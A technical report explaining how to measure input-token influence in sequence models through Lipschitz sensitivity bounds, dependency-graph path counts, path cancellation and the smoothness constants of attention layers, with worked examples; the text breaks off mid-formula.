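# Measuring the influence of input tokens on sequence models with sensitivity bounds and path counts

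## Background: tokens, dependency graphs and small changes

A sequence model is a computer program, nearly always a neural network, that computes an output from an ordered list of items. The best-known sequence models are the language models behind chat assistants, which predict how a text continues. A measure of token influence gives each item a number that expresses how much the output depends on it. People who build on language models want such numbers for debugging and auditing. Jin, Dong and Li (2026) point out in *RIFT* that they also want them for tracing which retrieved facts an answer used.

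An analyst can calculate a token's influence from the structure of the model. The analyst bounds how much any single step of the computation can magnify a change, multiplies that bound along each route from the token to the output, and adds the results. The sum is the token's absolute influence, and dividing it by the total for all tokens gives the relative influence.

In this report, the trained model's parameters stay fixed and only the tokens of one input vary. In machine learning, "influence" can also mean the effect of a training example on the finished model, which is a separate subject.

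### From tokens to a prediction

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. In their example, the model gives *all* a probability of 0.44 and *the* 0.33 after "So long and thanks for". To generate text, a program draws a word from this distribution, appends it and runs the model again. The model actually predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English tokens are mostly whole words, but the book's example of a 12-word German title comes to 27 tokens.

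The model first looks up each token's embedding in a table. An embedding is a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Further steps compute new vectors, called intermediate representations, from the embeddings. A layer is one round of this computation over all positions in the text, and large models stack dozens of layers. The last step, the read-out, turns the final representation into a prediction. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the read-out as normalising the final vector at the last position and multiplying it by a matrix with one row per vocabulary entry, which gives each entry a score, or logit. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

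Models differ mainly in how they combine representations between the embeddings and the read-out. A recurrent network takes the tokens one at a time and keeps a single running vector, the hidden state. At step *t* it multiplies the previous hidden state by one matrix and the new embedding by another, adds the products and applies a nonlinear function *f*:

hₜ = f(U hₜ₋₁ + W xₜ)

The network uses the same matrices U and W at every step, so whatever it retains of the first token at step 100 has passed through 99 further updates with those matrices. Jurafsky and Martin show how to "unroll" such a network by copying it once per token, which turns the loop into a chain of computations.

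Causal attention is the core of the transformer, the standard design for large language models. It keeps a separate vector for every position. To update position *i*, the layer computes a similarity score between that position's vector and the vector at each position up to and including *i*. The causal mask excludes every position after *i*. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to one, and the layer uses them to form a weighted sum of (linearly transformed) vectors. The original transformer, as Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe it in an earlier draft of their book, ran eight of these computations side by side in each layer, on vectors of 512 numbers. The layer adds the weighted sum to a direct copy of the old vector, and this copy is called the residual connection. A small feedforward network then processes each position separately, and the layer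 adds that result in the same way.

Changing one token alters the content that flows along a route. Because the attention weights depend on the tokens, the change may also alter how much flows along all the other routes.

### The dependency graph

*What makes Models Compositional?* (Ram, Klinger and Gray, 2024) describes recurrent networks, attention models and several other designs in a common form. An encoder turns tokens into embeddings, a processing step repeatedly combines vectors into new ones, and a read-out produces the output. The dependency graph records which vectors are used to compute which others for a given input. Its sources are the tokens, its nodes are the intermediate representations, and its sinks are the final representations that the read-out uses.

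One of their examples has five tokens and a processing step *g* that combines two vectors. Tokens 1 and 2 feed a node; call it A. Tokens 3 and 4 feed B. Then B and token 5 feed C, and A and C feed D, the only sink. Written as a formula, with e₁ to e₅ for the embeddings, the final representation is

D = g( g(e₁, e₂), g( g(e₃, e₄), e₅ ) )

A path follows edges from a token to a sink, and its length is the number of edges. Token 1 reaches D through A, a path of length 2. Token 3 passes through B and C, so its path has length 3. Every token in this graph has exactly one path. The same function may arrange another five-token input differently. In the companion example of Ram and colleagues, token 2 joins token 3 before token 1 joins them, and the path of token 2 grows from two edges to three.

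Attention produces many more paths. Suppose a model has three tokens, two causal attention layers and a read-out at position 3. The first layer produces a representation at each position, and all three feed the final representation, so every path from a token to the read-out has length 2. Token 1 feeds all three first-layer representations and therefore has three paths. Token 2 feeds only those at positions 2 and 3, which gives it two paths, and token 3 feeds only the one at position 3, which gives it one.

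This count assumes that a single edge joins a position to itself in the next layer, covering both the residual connection and the attention weight that the position places on itself. Jin and colleagues draw the graph this way, but drawing two separate edges would give five paths from token 1. Any number computed from the graph therefore depends partly on how the analyst chooses to draw it. Ram and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, a graph that connects every token directly to one sink fits any function and reveals nothing about how the function works.

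### Norms, Lipschitz constants and Jacobians

The usual measure of a vector's size is its norm, written ‖v‖, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For example, the vector (3, 4) has norm 5. The distance between two vectors is the norm of their difference, so changing an embedding "by 0.1" means moving it to a point 0.1 away, in any direction.

A Lipschitz constant limits how much a function can magnify such distances. A function has Lipschitz constant K if moving its input by some distance never moves its output by more than K times that distance. (Mathematicians often reserve the term for the smallest K that works.) For the sine function K = 1 works everywhere, so 1 is a global constant. Squaring has no global constant, because the curve of x² gets steeper without limit. On the interval from 0 to 4, however,

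|x² − y²| = (x + y) · |x − y| ≤ 8 · |x − y|,

and 8 is a local Lipschitz constant, good for that interval and no further.

Ram and colleagues apply this idea to the processing step *g* with a smoothness constant *c*. If one argument of *g* changes by some distance and the others stay fixed, the result changes by at most *c* times that distance. The constant is global, meaning that the same *c* must work for every argument and for changes of every size, so a step that behaved like squaring would not have one.

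A derivative gives a function's rate of change at a single point. The derivative of x² at x = 3 is 6, so raising x from 3 to 3.01 increases x² from 9 to 9.0601, about six times the change in x. When inputs and outputs are vectors, the derivative is a matrix, the Jacobian, whose entries give the rate at which each output number changes with each input number. The Jacobian norm is the largest factor by which this matrix can stretch a very small change. If a Jacobian has 3 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, it triples a small change in the first coordinate and halves one in the second, so its norm is 3. The norm at any point cannot exceed a Lipschitz constant that holds in the region around that point.

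*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to language models. For each token, it considers the Jacobian of the final representation with respect to that token's embedding. Computing the full matrix would take one backward pass (a sweep of derivative calculations from output to input) for each of the output's dimensions. The paper therefore chooses one direction in the output, for example the direction that raises the logit of a particular next word, and measures how fast a small change in each token's embedding can move the output that way. This takes a single backward pass for all the tokens in the prompt. In one example, that pass took 0.027 seconds, compared with 0.069 seconds for running the model forward.

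### Three meanings of "influence"

Three ways of measuring how much x² depends on x give different results. Suppose x can lie anywhere between 0 and 4, and it drops from 3 to 0. The local Lipschitz constant is 8, the steepest slope in that range, which bounds the change in x² at 8 × 3 = 24. The slope at the starting point is 6, and extending it over the whole distance gives an estimated change of 6 × 3 = 18. The actual change, from 9 to 0, is 9.

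A bound, a derivative and a replacement effect each describe a token's influence differently. A bound limits how far the output can move under any change of a given size, though it may be far larger than the actual movement. A derivative gives the rate at which the output changes for very small shifts in the token's embedding. The replacement effect is the change in output measured after swapping the token for another and rerunning the model. A valid bound limits both the derivative and the replacement effect, after accounting for the distance between the two embeddings. The derivative and the replacement effect do not limit each other, so either can be large while the other is close to zero.

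In one test, Jin and colleagues hide records such as "river: M" among filler prose and ask the model for the value that belongs to one key. A miniature version is "river: M. The afternoon was dry. river:", where the right continuation is M. In a toy model, each embedding is a single number, and the score for M is the sum of two parts. The letter contributes five times its number, limited to the range 0 to 10, and the word *dry* contributes half its number. The numbers are 3 for M, −1 for an unused letter T, 1 for *dry* and 1.2 for *warm*. M and *dry* each have one path, of length 1, and the smallest constant that covers both is 5.

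| Question | M | dry |
|---|---|---|
| Bound: largest possible movement per unit of change | 5 | 5 |
| Derivative at the present input | 0 | 0.5 |
| Replacement effect (M by T, *dry* by *warm*) | 10 | 0.1 |

The bound is the same for the answer letter and the filler. The derivative is larger for the filler, because the letter's contribution is already at its maximum and a small change leaves it there. The replacement effect is a hundred times larger for the letter. All three rows are correct. A finer bound, with a separate constant for each edge, would be 5 for the letter and 0.5 for the filler. That order is right in this case, but the values are still a poor guide to the size of the gap.

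Real models show a milder form of the same disagreement. Jin and colleagues replaced tokens with others of the same class (a letter with an unused letter, or a filler word with another filler word) and recorded how the model's preference for its answer over an unrelated letter changed. They compared these effects with a common derivative-based score, the gradient multiplied by the input. On their synthetic prompts, the rank correlation was only 0.18 to 0.33, where 1 means identical orderings and around 0 means unrelated ones. Noise in the experiment accounts for some of this but probably not most, since two different random replacements of the same token agreed at 0.59 to 0.71. Their imperfect agreement also shows that the effect of a replacement depends on both the old token and the new one.

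Derivatives can still be a useful guide to larger changes. Liu and colleagues set the embeddings of the highest-scoring tokens to zero and measured the drop in the log-probability of the correct next word. In all six models they tried, the drop was much larger than when they zeroed random tokens. A score can do well on this test by finding a group of tokens that matter together, up to a fifth of the passage, and still do poorly on the test by Jin and colleagues, which requires correctly ranking a dozen individual tokens within each prompt.

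## Absolute and relative influence: the definition and the bound it proves

Ram and colleagues designed absolute and relative influence to measure how complex a model's way of combining tokens is, rather than to explain single predictions. They start from the linguistic principle of compositionality, which holds that the meaning of a whole depends on the meanings of its parts and on how the parts combine. A model that has learned "walk twice" and "jump" should therefore be able to handle "jump twice". Researchers have built benchmarks for this ability, such as SCAN and COGS, but transformers fail in some studies and succeed in others. Ram and colleagues argued that explaining the failures properly requires a mathematical measure of compositionality.

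Some candidate measures can be counted directly from the dependency graph: the largest number of edges into (k) and out of (q) a node, and the number of sinks (m). These counts don't account for depth, which matters because a change close to the tokens passes through more processing steps than one close to the output, and every step may enlarge it. Absolute influence accounts for both depth and the smoothness of the steps. When a token's absolute influence is small, its effect stays local, and more of what the model computes for one sentence carries over to another that differs in that token. *A Survey on Compositional Learning of AI Models* (2024) lists this stability under local changes, or "localism", among the properties the framework makes measurable.

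### The definition

A model f consists of the parts introduced earlier: the token encoder e, the dependency graph D(X) for the input X, the processing step g and the read-out h. The embedding eᵢ = e(xᵢ, i) depends on the token xᵢ and its position i, but not on its neighbours. The output is

f(X) = h( g applied along D(X) to e₁, …, e_L )

Ram and colleagues allow g to be a list of functions, one for each layer, so a transformer with different weights in every layer still fits the definition. The smoothness constant must then hold for every function in the list.

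In symbols, the constant is any c > 0 that satisfies

‖ g(…, v + ε, …) − g(…, v, …) ‖ ≤ c · ‖ε‖

for every argument v and every change ε. The absolute influence of token i adds up one term for each path P from that token to a sink, where |P| is the number of edges on the path. The relative influence divides by the total:

δᵢ = Σ c^|P|  βᵢ = δᵢ / (δ₁ + … + δ_L)

The original terms for δ and β are the absolute and relative "locus of influence". If every token in an input of length L had the same δ, each β would be 1/L. Ram and colleagues read a β above 1/L as a sign that the token has an outsized effect on the computation. Neither δ nor β includes the read-out, which has its own constant in the bound below.

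### A small graph, and why the ranking can reverse

In the five-token example from the previous section, D = g( g(e₁, e₂), g( g(e₃, e₄), e₅ ) ), tokens 1, 2 and 5 have one path of two edges each, and tokens 3 and 4 have one path of three. Therefore

δ₁ = δ₂ = δ₅ = c²  δ₃ = δ₄ = c³

and the total is 3c² + 2c³. Dividing by it gives

β₁ = 1 / (2c + 3)  β₃ = c / (2c + 3)

At c = 2, token 1 has a relative influence of 1/7 and token 3 has 2/7. At c = 0.5, the values are 1/4 and 1/8, so token 1 has twice the influence of token 3. The order changes at c = 1, where δ is the number of paths and all five tokens have a relative influence of 1/5. Each additional edge raises a token's score when c is above 1 and lowers it when c is below 1. Ram and colleagues conclude that token 3 has more influence than token 1 when c > 1. Their argument that changes near the tokens can matter more than changes near the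 output depends on the same condition.

The reversal shows that the definition needs to specify the smallest constant that satisfies the inequality. The inequality only sets an upper limit, so a step that satisfies it with c = 0.5 also satisfies it with c = 2. Both are valid smoothness constants for the same model, but they give opposite rankings of its tokens. In practice, an analyst often has only an upper estimate of the smallest constant. If that constant is below 1 and the estimate is above 1, the bound still holds but the ranking is reversed.

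### A larger graph with many paths

In the second example of Ram and colleagues, seven tokens feed a graph in which g takes three arguments. With letters for the nodes, the edges are:

- P₁ = g(e₁, e₂, e₃), P₂ = g(e₂, e₃, e₄), P₃ = g(e₃, e₅, e₇), P₄ = g(e₄, e₅, e₆), P₅ = g(e₅, e₆, e₇)
- Q₁ = g(P₁, P₂, P₃), Q₂ = g(P₁, P₃, P₄), Q₃ = g(P₂, P₄, P₅), Q₄ = g(P₃, P₄, P₅)
- R = g(Q₁, Q₂, Q₃), S = g(Q₂, Q₃, Q₄), T = g(S, Q₃, Q₄)

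R and T are the sinks. Nobody has to list the paths one by one, because a single sweep backwards from the sinks gives the sums. Q₁ feeds only R, so its paths add up to c. Q₂ feeds R directly and T through S, which gives c + c². Q₃ feeds R, T and S, for 2c + c², and Q₄ feeds T and S, for c + c². The score of a node one level down is c times the sum of the scores of the nodes it feeds. P₃, P₄ and P₅ then have 3c² + 2c³, 4c² + 3c³ and 3c² + 2c³. Token 5 feeds exactly these three, so

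δ₅ = c · (10c² + 7c³) = 7c⁴ + 10c³

The same sweep covers all the tokens:

| Token | Paths of 3 edges | Paths of 4 edges | β at c = 0.5 | β at c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.043 | 0.040 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 0.103 | 0.091 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 0.171 | 0.162 |
| 4 | 7 | 4 | 0.154 | 0.152 |
| 5 | 10 | 7 | 0.231 | 0.242 |
| 6 | 7 | 5 | 0.162 | 0.172 |
| 7 | 6 | 4 | 0.137 | 0.141 |

The total is 27c⁴ + 45c³. The preprint by Ram and colleagues, the published conference paper, and a workshop abstract from the same year all give 9 instead of 10 in δ₅ and 39 instead of 45 in the total. This slip does not affect their conclusion. Token 5 has about a quarter of the total influence and token 1 has about a twenty-fifth, while an equal share would be one seventh.

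Token 5 also ranks above token 1 whatever the value of c, because it has more paths of both lengths. Tokens 3 and 6 have twelve paths each, but token 6 has more long ones, so their order reverses at c = 1.

### The bound and its proof

The main justification for δ is a result that Ram and colleagues prove as their Lemma 1. Let X̃ be the input X with token j replaced by another token, and let ẽⱼ be the new embedding at that position. Then

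| f(X̃) − f(X) | ≤ γ · δⱼ · ‖ẽⱼ − eⱼ‖

where γ is the Lipschitz constant of the read-out. The lemma rests on these assumptions:

- The output is a single real number, such as one logit or the difference between two. The identity of the predicted token will not do, because it jumps from one value to another and no Lipschitz constant covers a jump.
- The read-out moves by at most γ times the sum of the distances that the sinks move.
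- The condition on c holds for all arguments of g and for changes of every size.
- Only token j changes, and the other embeddings stay as they were.
- The dependency graph is the same before and after, D(X̃) = D(X). A replacement that makes the model combine its tokens in a different order falls outside the lemma.

**One processing step.** The condition on c covers a change in one argument of g, but several arguments of a node may move at once. Suppose a and b move to a′ and b′. Adding and subtracting g(a, b′) splits the change into two parts:

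g(a′, b′) − g(a, b) = [ g(a′, b′) − g(a, b′) ] + [ g(a, b′) − g(a, b) ]

Only one argument changes within each bracket, so the condition limits the lengths of the brackets to c‖a′ − a‖ and c‖b′ − b‖. By the triangle inequality, the node moves by at most c‖a′ − a‖ + c‖b′ − b‖. A node with k arguments needs k brackets instead of two. The proof uses the mixed value g(a, b′), which the model computes in neither run, so a constant that holds only for combinations of vectors that actually occur is not enough.

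**The whole graph.** Write r(n) for the distance that node n moves, and d for ‖ẽⱼ − eⱼ‖. The changed token moves by d and the other tokens by 0. For every other node, the previous step gives

r(n) ≤ c · (sum of r over the nodes that feed n)

We apply the same inequality to each of those nodes, then to the nodes that feed them, and so on until we reach the tokens. Each edge in a chain contributes a factor of c. Chains that end at an unchanged token contribute nothing, and the chains that end at token j are exactly the paths from j to n. So r(n) is at most d times the sum of c^|P| over those paths P.

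Summing this over all the sinks gives δⱼ · d, and the read-out multiplies this sum by at most γ, which completes the proof.

Suppose the embedding of token 3 in the five-token graph shifts by d. Node B then moves by at most c·d. Node C moves by at most c²·d because token 5 has not changed, and the sink D moves by at most c³·d because node A has not changed. With c = 2, γ = 1 and d = 0.1, the output can move by at most 0.8, compared with at most 0.4 for the same shift in token 1.

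No tighter bound can be derived from the graph, c and γ alone. Suppose embeddings are single numbers, the step g adds its arguments and multiplies the sum by c, and the read-out returns the sum of the sinks. Then, in any graph, changing token j's embedding by d changes the output by exactly δⱼ · d.

Ram and colleagues also derive a version of the bound that holds for every token. If C is the largest distance between two embeddings at the same position, and δ is the largest absolute influence of any token, then replacing any one token changes the output by at most C·γ·δ. Neither result uses relative influence.

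### Paths that cancel

Changing a sign in the processing step is enough to make the bound far exceed the effect. Take three tokens x, y and z, again with single numbers as embeddings, and let g(a, b) = c(a − b). The model first computes u = g(x, y) and w = g(x, z), and its output is

g(u, w) = c · ( c(x − y) − c(x − z) ) = c²(z − y)

Token x has two paths of length 2, and the other tokens have one each. Its absolute influence δ is 2c² and its relative influence β is 1/2, twice that of y or z. But x cancels out of the output, so replacing it has no effect, even though δ can be arbitrarily large (at c = 10 it is 200). If g added its arguments instead of subtracting them, the output would be c²(2x + y + z), and changing x would have twice the effect of changing y or z by the same amount. The two models have the same graph, the same c, and the same δ and β for every token.

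The chain rule of calculus shows where the information disappears. The derivative of a sink with respect to a token's embedding is an exact sum over paths,

∂(sink)/∂eⱼ = Σ over paths P of (product of the Jacobians along P)

and each product has a sign, or, when the representations are vectors, a direction. In the subtraction model the two products for x are +c² and −c², which add up to zero. The triangle inequality replaces each of them by its size before adding, and gives 2c².

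Multiplying constants along a path also loses information. Suppose one step triples the first coordinate of a small change and halves the second, and the next step does the opposite. Each step has norm 3, so the bound for the path is 9, but the two steps together multiply each coordinate by only 1.5. This loss can occur even in a graph where every token has a single path, whereas cancellation between paths requires at least two.

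Whether paths cancel may depend on the other tokens. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) studies a toy network that computes a + b − ab from two inputs, a and b. The input a reaches the output directly and through a hidden unit. If a and b stay between −1 and 1 and the hidden unit computes the product ab, no edge has a slope above 1, so we can take c = 1 and the absolute influence of a is 2. At b = −1 the output is 2a − 1, which moves twice as far as a does, so the bound is exact. At b = 1 the output is 1 whatever a is. Any score that depends only on the graph and c is the same in both cases.

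### Keeping the signs

An analyst can keep the signs by calculating the path terms instead of bounding them. Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, did this for an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what enters and leaves a separate memory vector. They studied how the model chooses between a singular and a plural verb, such as "runs" and "run" after "boys", and defined the output as the score of the correct form minus the score of the incorrect one. For the noun, they constructed a number-neutral embedding halfway between its singular and plural embeddings, then moved in a straight line from there to the actual embedding. At points along the line, they multiplied the derivatives along each path through the network, and they averaged the products over those points. Multiplying these averages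 by the total change in the embedding gives path terms that add up exactly to the change in the output, whether the change is large or small.

The number of paths rises quickly with the distance between subject and verb. Lu and colleagues count 16 when the verb follows immediately, 6,946 with a prepositional phrase in between, and 41,561 when an adverb follows the phrase. The same path has the largest positive term in all these cases. It enters the second layer's memory at the subject and stays there until the verb. For singular subjects, it accounts for 47% of the positive total in the shortest sentences and 7% in the longest, still a large share for one path among so many.

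Nouns between the subject and the verb show why the sign of an influence score matters. An "attractor" is an intervening noun whose number differs from the subject's, and it tends to push the model towards the wrong verb form. In the sentences with a prepositional phrase, a plural attractor after a singular subject had a positive total in only 23% of cases, and a singular attractor after a plural subject in 6%. When the intervening noun agreed with the subject, the total was positive in 82% of cases for singular subjects and 95% for plural ones. The main path from the attractor has the same form as the main path from the subject, so in an unsigned score the two nouns appear to have the same kind of influence.

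Lu and colleagues then disabled the main path from the intervening noun by replacing the activations on it with their averages. The model's accuracy rose from 74% to 94% with singular subjects and plural attractors, and from 80% to 92% with plural subjects and singular attractors. When the noun agreed with the subject, accuracy stayed at 95% for singular nouns and fell from 97% to 91% for plural ones. The attractor's absolute influence could have shown that the noun was able to change the verb, but not that removing the noun's contribution would help.

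The net total hides opposing paths that cancel. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues used path terms equivalent to those of Lu and colleagues to study small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. In one network they chose a hidden unit that was very active on images of a 3 but contributed little to the score for "3". The positive and negative totals over the 16,384 paths from this unit nearly cancelled for "3", although they were about as large as the totals behind the unit's strong effects on the scores for "8" and "9". The sum of the path terms' absolute values measures this hidden activity. It differs from δ, which adds worst-case sizes that the actual terms may never approach.

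Cancellation can also mislead derivative-based methods inside language models. *AtP* (2024) examines a method that uses derivatives to estimate how much the output would change if a component of the model, such as a neuron, had a different activation. Some components with a real effect received estimates near zero because the derivative along the direct route to the output cancelled the derivative along routes through later layers. When two large terms nearly cancel, a small error in either can be large relative to their sum. Setting the derivative to zero at one later layer at a time broke up the cancellation and recovered many of these components. Two of the components with the largest corrected errors had direct effects 12.2 and 5.35 times their total effects, while the median ratio was 0.77 among components with any direct effect.

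### What the two theorems use the measures for

Ram and colleagues use the lemma in two theorems about whole classes of models. They define a class by its limits on k, q and m, and by the largest absolute influence δ and the largest relative influence β of any token in any input. They consider functions with a small δ and a β near 1/L the most local, but perhaps not practical. With a large δ and a β near 1/L, all the tokens interact heavily. They consider a large δ with a β well above 1/L more realistic, because a few tokens then have great influence and the rest leave some structure to exploit.

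The approximation theorem concerns models whose dependency graph is the same for all inputs of a given length. It compares them with target functions whose graph varies with the input, as it would if it followed the grammar of each sentence. The worst-case error of the fixed-graph model lies between two limits:

C₁ · δ ≤ worst-case error ≤ C₂ · δ/β

Here C₁ and C₂ are constants. The proof of the upper limit takes two graphs of the same shape that put the tokens in different places, so running the fixed graph is the same as running the target function on reordered tokens. The lemma bounds the error from each misplaced token, and these bounds add up to a multiple of the total absolute influence, which equals δ/β. In the five-token graph at c = 2, for instance, δ is 8 and β is 2/7, so the total absolute influence is 28. For a given δ, a smaller β makes the limit worse because more tokens have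 a large influence.

The lower limit is much less well supported. Ram and colleagues assume that, for the token with the greatest influence, the actual change in the output equals a constant κ times δ times the distance between the embeddings, so that the sensitivity bound is attained up to a constant factor. Functions that add up their paths satisfy this, but it fails for a token whose paths cancel, such as x in the subtraction model. The proof also assumes that changing many tokens affects the output at least as much as changing one of them. This is not true in general. Swapping the two tokens in x + y leaves the sum unchanged, although replacing either one alone would change it. Finally, the target function is chosen after the fixed-graph model, so the result does not establish the more interesting claim that some particular target defeats every fixed-graph model.

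The generalisation theorem is about new combinations of familiar parts. Suppose that one part of a sentence can take 100 forms and another part can take 100. A training set of a few hundred sentences can show every form at least once, though there are 10,000 combinations. Ram and colleagues restrict the theorem to graphs in which g has two arguments, there is one sink and every token has exactly one path. They also assume that the encoder and the graph are already known, so that the model has to learn only g and h, and that it fits its training data almost perfectly. With N training examples, the gap between the average error on new inputs and the average error in training is, with high probability, at most

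C_N · γ · δ + (2N · C_N · γ · δ + 1) · √( 2 ln(2/ξ) / N )

where ξ is part of the permitted probability of failure. The absolute influence enters because an unfamiliar combination differs from the nearest familiar one at some node, and the difference then travels along a single path to the sink. There is no cancellation to worry about with one path per token. A high δ loosens the guarantee, but this does not mean that the model will generalise badly.

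The practical value of the guarantee depends on C_N. Ram and colleagues point out that if C_N shrinks in proportion to 1/N, the gap closes at the usual statistical rate of 1/√N. In their proof, however, C_N depends on the distance from a new combination to the nearest one in the training set. If the representations are spread smoothly over a space of two or more dimensions, the radius they use for this distance shrinks more slowly than 1/√N, and the bound then grows with more training data. The theorem gives a reason to prefer models with a small δ, other things being equal, but is little help in predicting the error of an actual model. For ordinary recurrent networks with c above 1, δ also grows exponentially with the length of the input, so the bound depends heavily on the size of the smoothness constant.

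## The smoothness constant: how much one layer can magnify a change

The bound on a token's effect assumes that no processing step can magnify a change by more than a factor of *c*, whatever the input or the size of the change. For multiplication by a matrix, this constant is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. Many common nonlinear functions in neural networks have a constant of 1 or less. Standard attention has no such constant unless something limits the size of its inputs. Even then, the product of the layers' constants can be so large that the bound permits almost any effect.

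### Why standard attention has no global constant

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that no finite constant bounds how much the usual form of attention can magnify a change. In this form, the scores are dot products of linearly transformed vectors. Changing a token's vector alters the content that attention passes on, and this effect is bounded because the attention weights add up to one. But the change also alters the scores, and therefore the weights. A given change in one vector shifts a score more when the other vector in the dot product is larger. The shift then moves weight between vectors that may be far apart. Both the size of the shift and the distance between the vectors grow with the size of the representations.

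Suppose the representations at three positions are the single numbers *s*, −*s* and 0, the score of two positions is the product of their numbers, and the last position attends to all three. Its scores are all 0, so each weight is 1/3 and the output is the average, 0. Raising the last number slightly gives it a positive score with *s* and a negative score with −*s*, which shifts weight from −*s* to *s*. The output rises at a rate of (1 + 2s²)/3, which grows with the square of *s*.

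| s | Rate of change at 0 | Output after raising the last number from 0 to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 67 | 5.8 |
| 100 | 6,667 | 100 |

In the last row, a change of 0.1 moves nearly all the weight onto one token. Any proposed *c* fails when *s* is large enough. The proof by Kim and colleagues uses the same arrangement with any number of tokens. One position holds a zero, and the derivative of its output contains the variance of the representations, which has no upper limit.

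The scores also matter when a different token changes. With single numbers again, let position *i* place the weight pⱼ on token *j*, and let f be its output. The derivative of f with respect to xⱼ is

pⱼ · ( 1 + xᵢ · (xⱼ − f) )

The 1 accounts for the content that flows along the edge, and the second term accounts for the shift in the weights. Doubling all the representations while the weights stay the same would quadruple the second term and leave the 1 unchanged.

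### Attention on bounded inputs

In practice, transformers limit the inputs of attention through layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Every vector that enters attention then has a norm below some radius R, which depends only on the learned parameters. Kim and colleagues point out that attention has a finite constant on a bounded region, but that a very large constant is little help. *A Mathematical Theory of Attention* (Vuckovic, Baratin and Tachet des Combes, 2020) also derives finite constants under assumptions of this kind.

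Normalisation has its own smoothness constant. Dividing by a standard deviation close to zero greatly magnifies small differences, so implementations add a small number to the variance before taking the square root. If that number is 10⁻⁵, a common choice, the division can still magnify a change about 316 times.

Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, calculated how the constant of an attention layer depends on the number of tokens *n*. They treat the whole sequence as one long vector, so the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared sizes at all positions. For one causal attention computation, they prove that the constant is at most

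√3 · ‖V‖ · √( ‖A‖² R⁴ (n + 1) + n )

Here V is the matrix that transforms the vectors before attention adds them up, A is the matrix that determines the scores, and the norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The bound grows like √*n*. If every position attends to the same token, a change in that token appears at all *n* positions, and the combined change is √*n* times as large. For attention without a causal mask, Castin and colleagues also prove that some inputs reach this rate of growth for any realistic length of text. Other inputs are far less sensitive. For example, if all *n* vectors are identical and V is the identity matrix, the local constant is 1 for every *n*.

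The square root of *n* does not carry over to *c*, because *c* describes a single edge of the dependency graph. The spread of one change to many positions enters absolute influence through the number of paths. A limit for one edge follows from the Jacobian formula in the same paper. When a single token's vector changes, the output at one position changes in three ways:

- The content that the position receives changes by at most ‖V‖ times the distance.
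- The token's score changes, which shifts the weights and adds at most ½ · ‖V‖ · ‖A‖ · R² times the distance.
- If the token is at that same position, all the scores there change as well, which adds at most ‖V‖ · ‖A‖ · R² times the distance.

So we can take c = ‖V‖ · (1 + 1.5 · ‖A‖ · R²) for one attention computation, however long the text is. Castin and colleagues estimated, from measurements on the trained early transformer language models BERT and GPT-2, that R² times a quantity no larger than ‖A‖ is between a hundred and a thousand. The formula therefore gives a *c* of at least a hundred times ‖V‖ for a single layer.

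### Attention on real text

To find out how close real text comes to the worst case, Castin and colleagues cut *Alice in Wonderland* and a collection of news articles into sequences of 2 to 100 tokens, ten for each even length. They ran the sequences through the models, recorded the vectors entering a chosen attention layer, and computed the norm of that layer's Jacobian at those vectors. At 100 tokens the full Jacobian has 76,800 rows, so instead of building it, they repeatedly applied it and its transpose to a random vector, which turns the vector towards the direction that the Jacobian stretches most.

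For BERT and for GPT-2 with random parameters, the norm grew roughly like the fourth root of *n*. Quadrupling the length of the text raised the norm by about 40%, whereas in the worst case it would have doubled. Artificial inputs with one vector at one point and all the others at a second point did produce square-root growth. In the random GPT-2, this happened only when the vectors were more than three times as large as those from real text.

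Trained GPT-2 was an exception, since its norm could grow faster than the square root of *n*. The vectors entering its attention layers changed in size with the length of the text, probably because of how GPT-2 learns to represent positions. This is consistent with the theorem, which holds R fixed. But it means the fourth root is an observation about particular models on short texts, and extrapolating it to prompts of many thousands of tokens would require new measurements.

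### A local bound that uses the attention weights

The bounds so far assume the least favourable attention weights. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, put the actual weights into the bound. Weights shift easily when a position divides its attention between two tokens, and hardly at all when one token already has nearly everything. If p₁ and p₂ are a position's largest and second-largest weights, a small change in its scores can change its weights by at most

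p₁ · (1 − p₁ + p₂)

times as much. This factor is 0.5 when two tokens have half the weight each, which is the maximum. It is 0.04 when the weights are 0.98 and 0.02, and 0.01 when a hundred tokens share the weight equally.

The bound for a whole layer takes the largest value of this factor across positions and multiplies it by the term for shifting attention weights. Another term, for the content that attention passes on, is smallest when attention is uniform and reaches √n when every position attends fully to the same token, so concentrating attention on a token does not make the layer insensitive to that token.

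Yudin and colleagues tested the bound on a large vision transformer, a model that treats patches of a picture as tokens. On 5,000 pictures of 196 patches each, their bound was considerably closer to the true Jacobian norm than the bound of Castin and colleagues, even though in theory it can grow faster with *n*. They did not test language models.

A local bound like this is valid near the current input, but replacing a token may move the model far from it. Suppose a position's weights change from 0.98 and 0.02 to 0.02 and 0.98. The factor is 0.04 at both ends, but it reaches 0.5 on the way, when the weights are equal. A bound for the whole replacement has to use the largest value along the way.

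Some newer models use sparse attention, in which each position attends to only a few tokens. Fan and Tan (2026), in *On the Trade-off Between Information Loss and Generalization in Sparse Attention*, note that choosing the *k* highest-scoring tokens makes the layer discontinuous. An arbitrarily small change can push one token out of the selection and bring in another with a very different vector, so no *c* exists even on bounded inputs. When the selection is fixed in advance, they prove that the constant is at most

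W + γ² W³ M / √d

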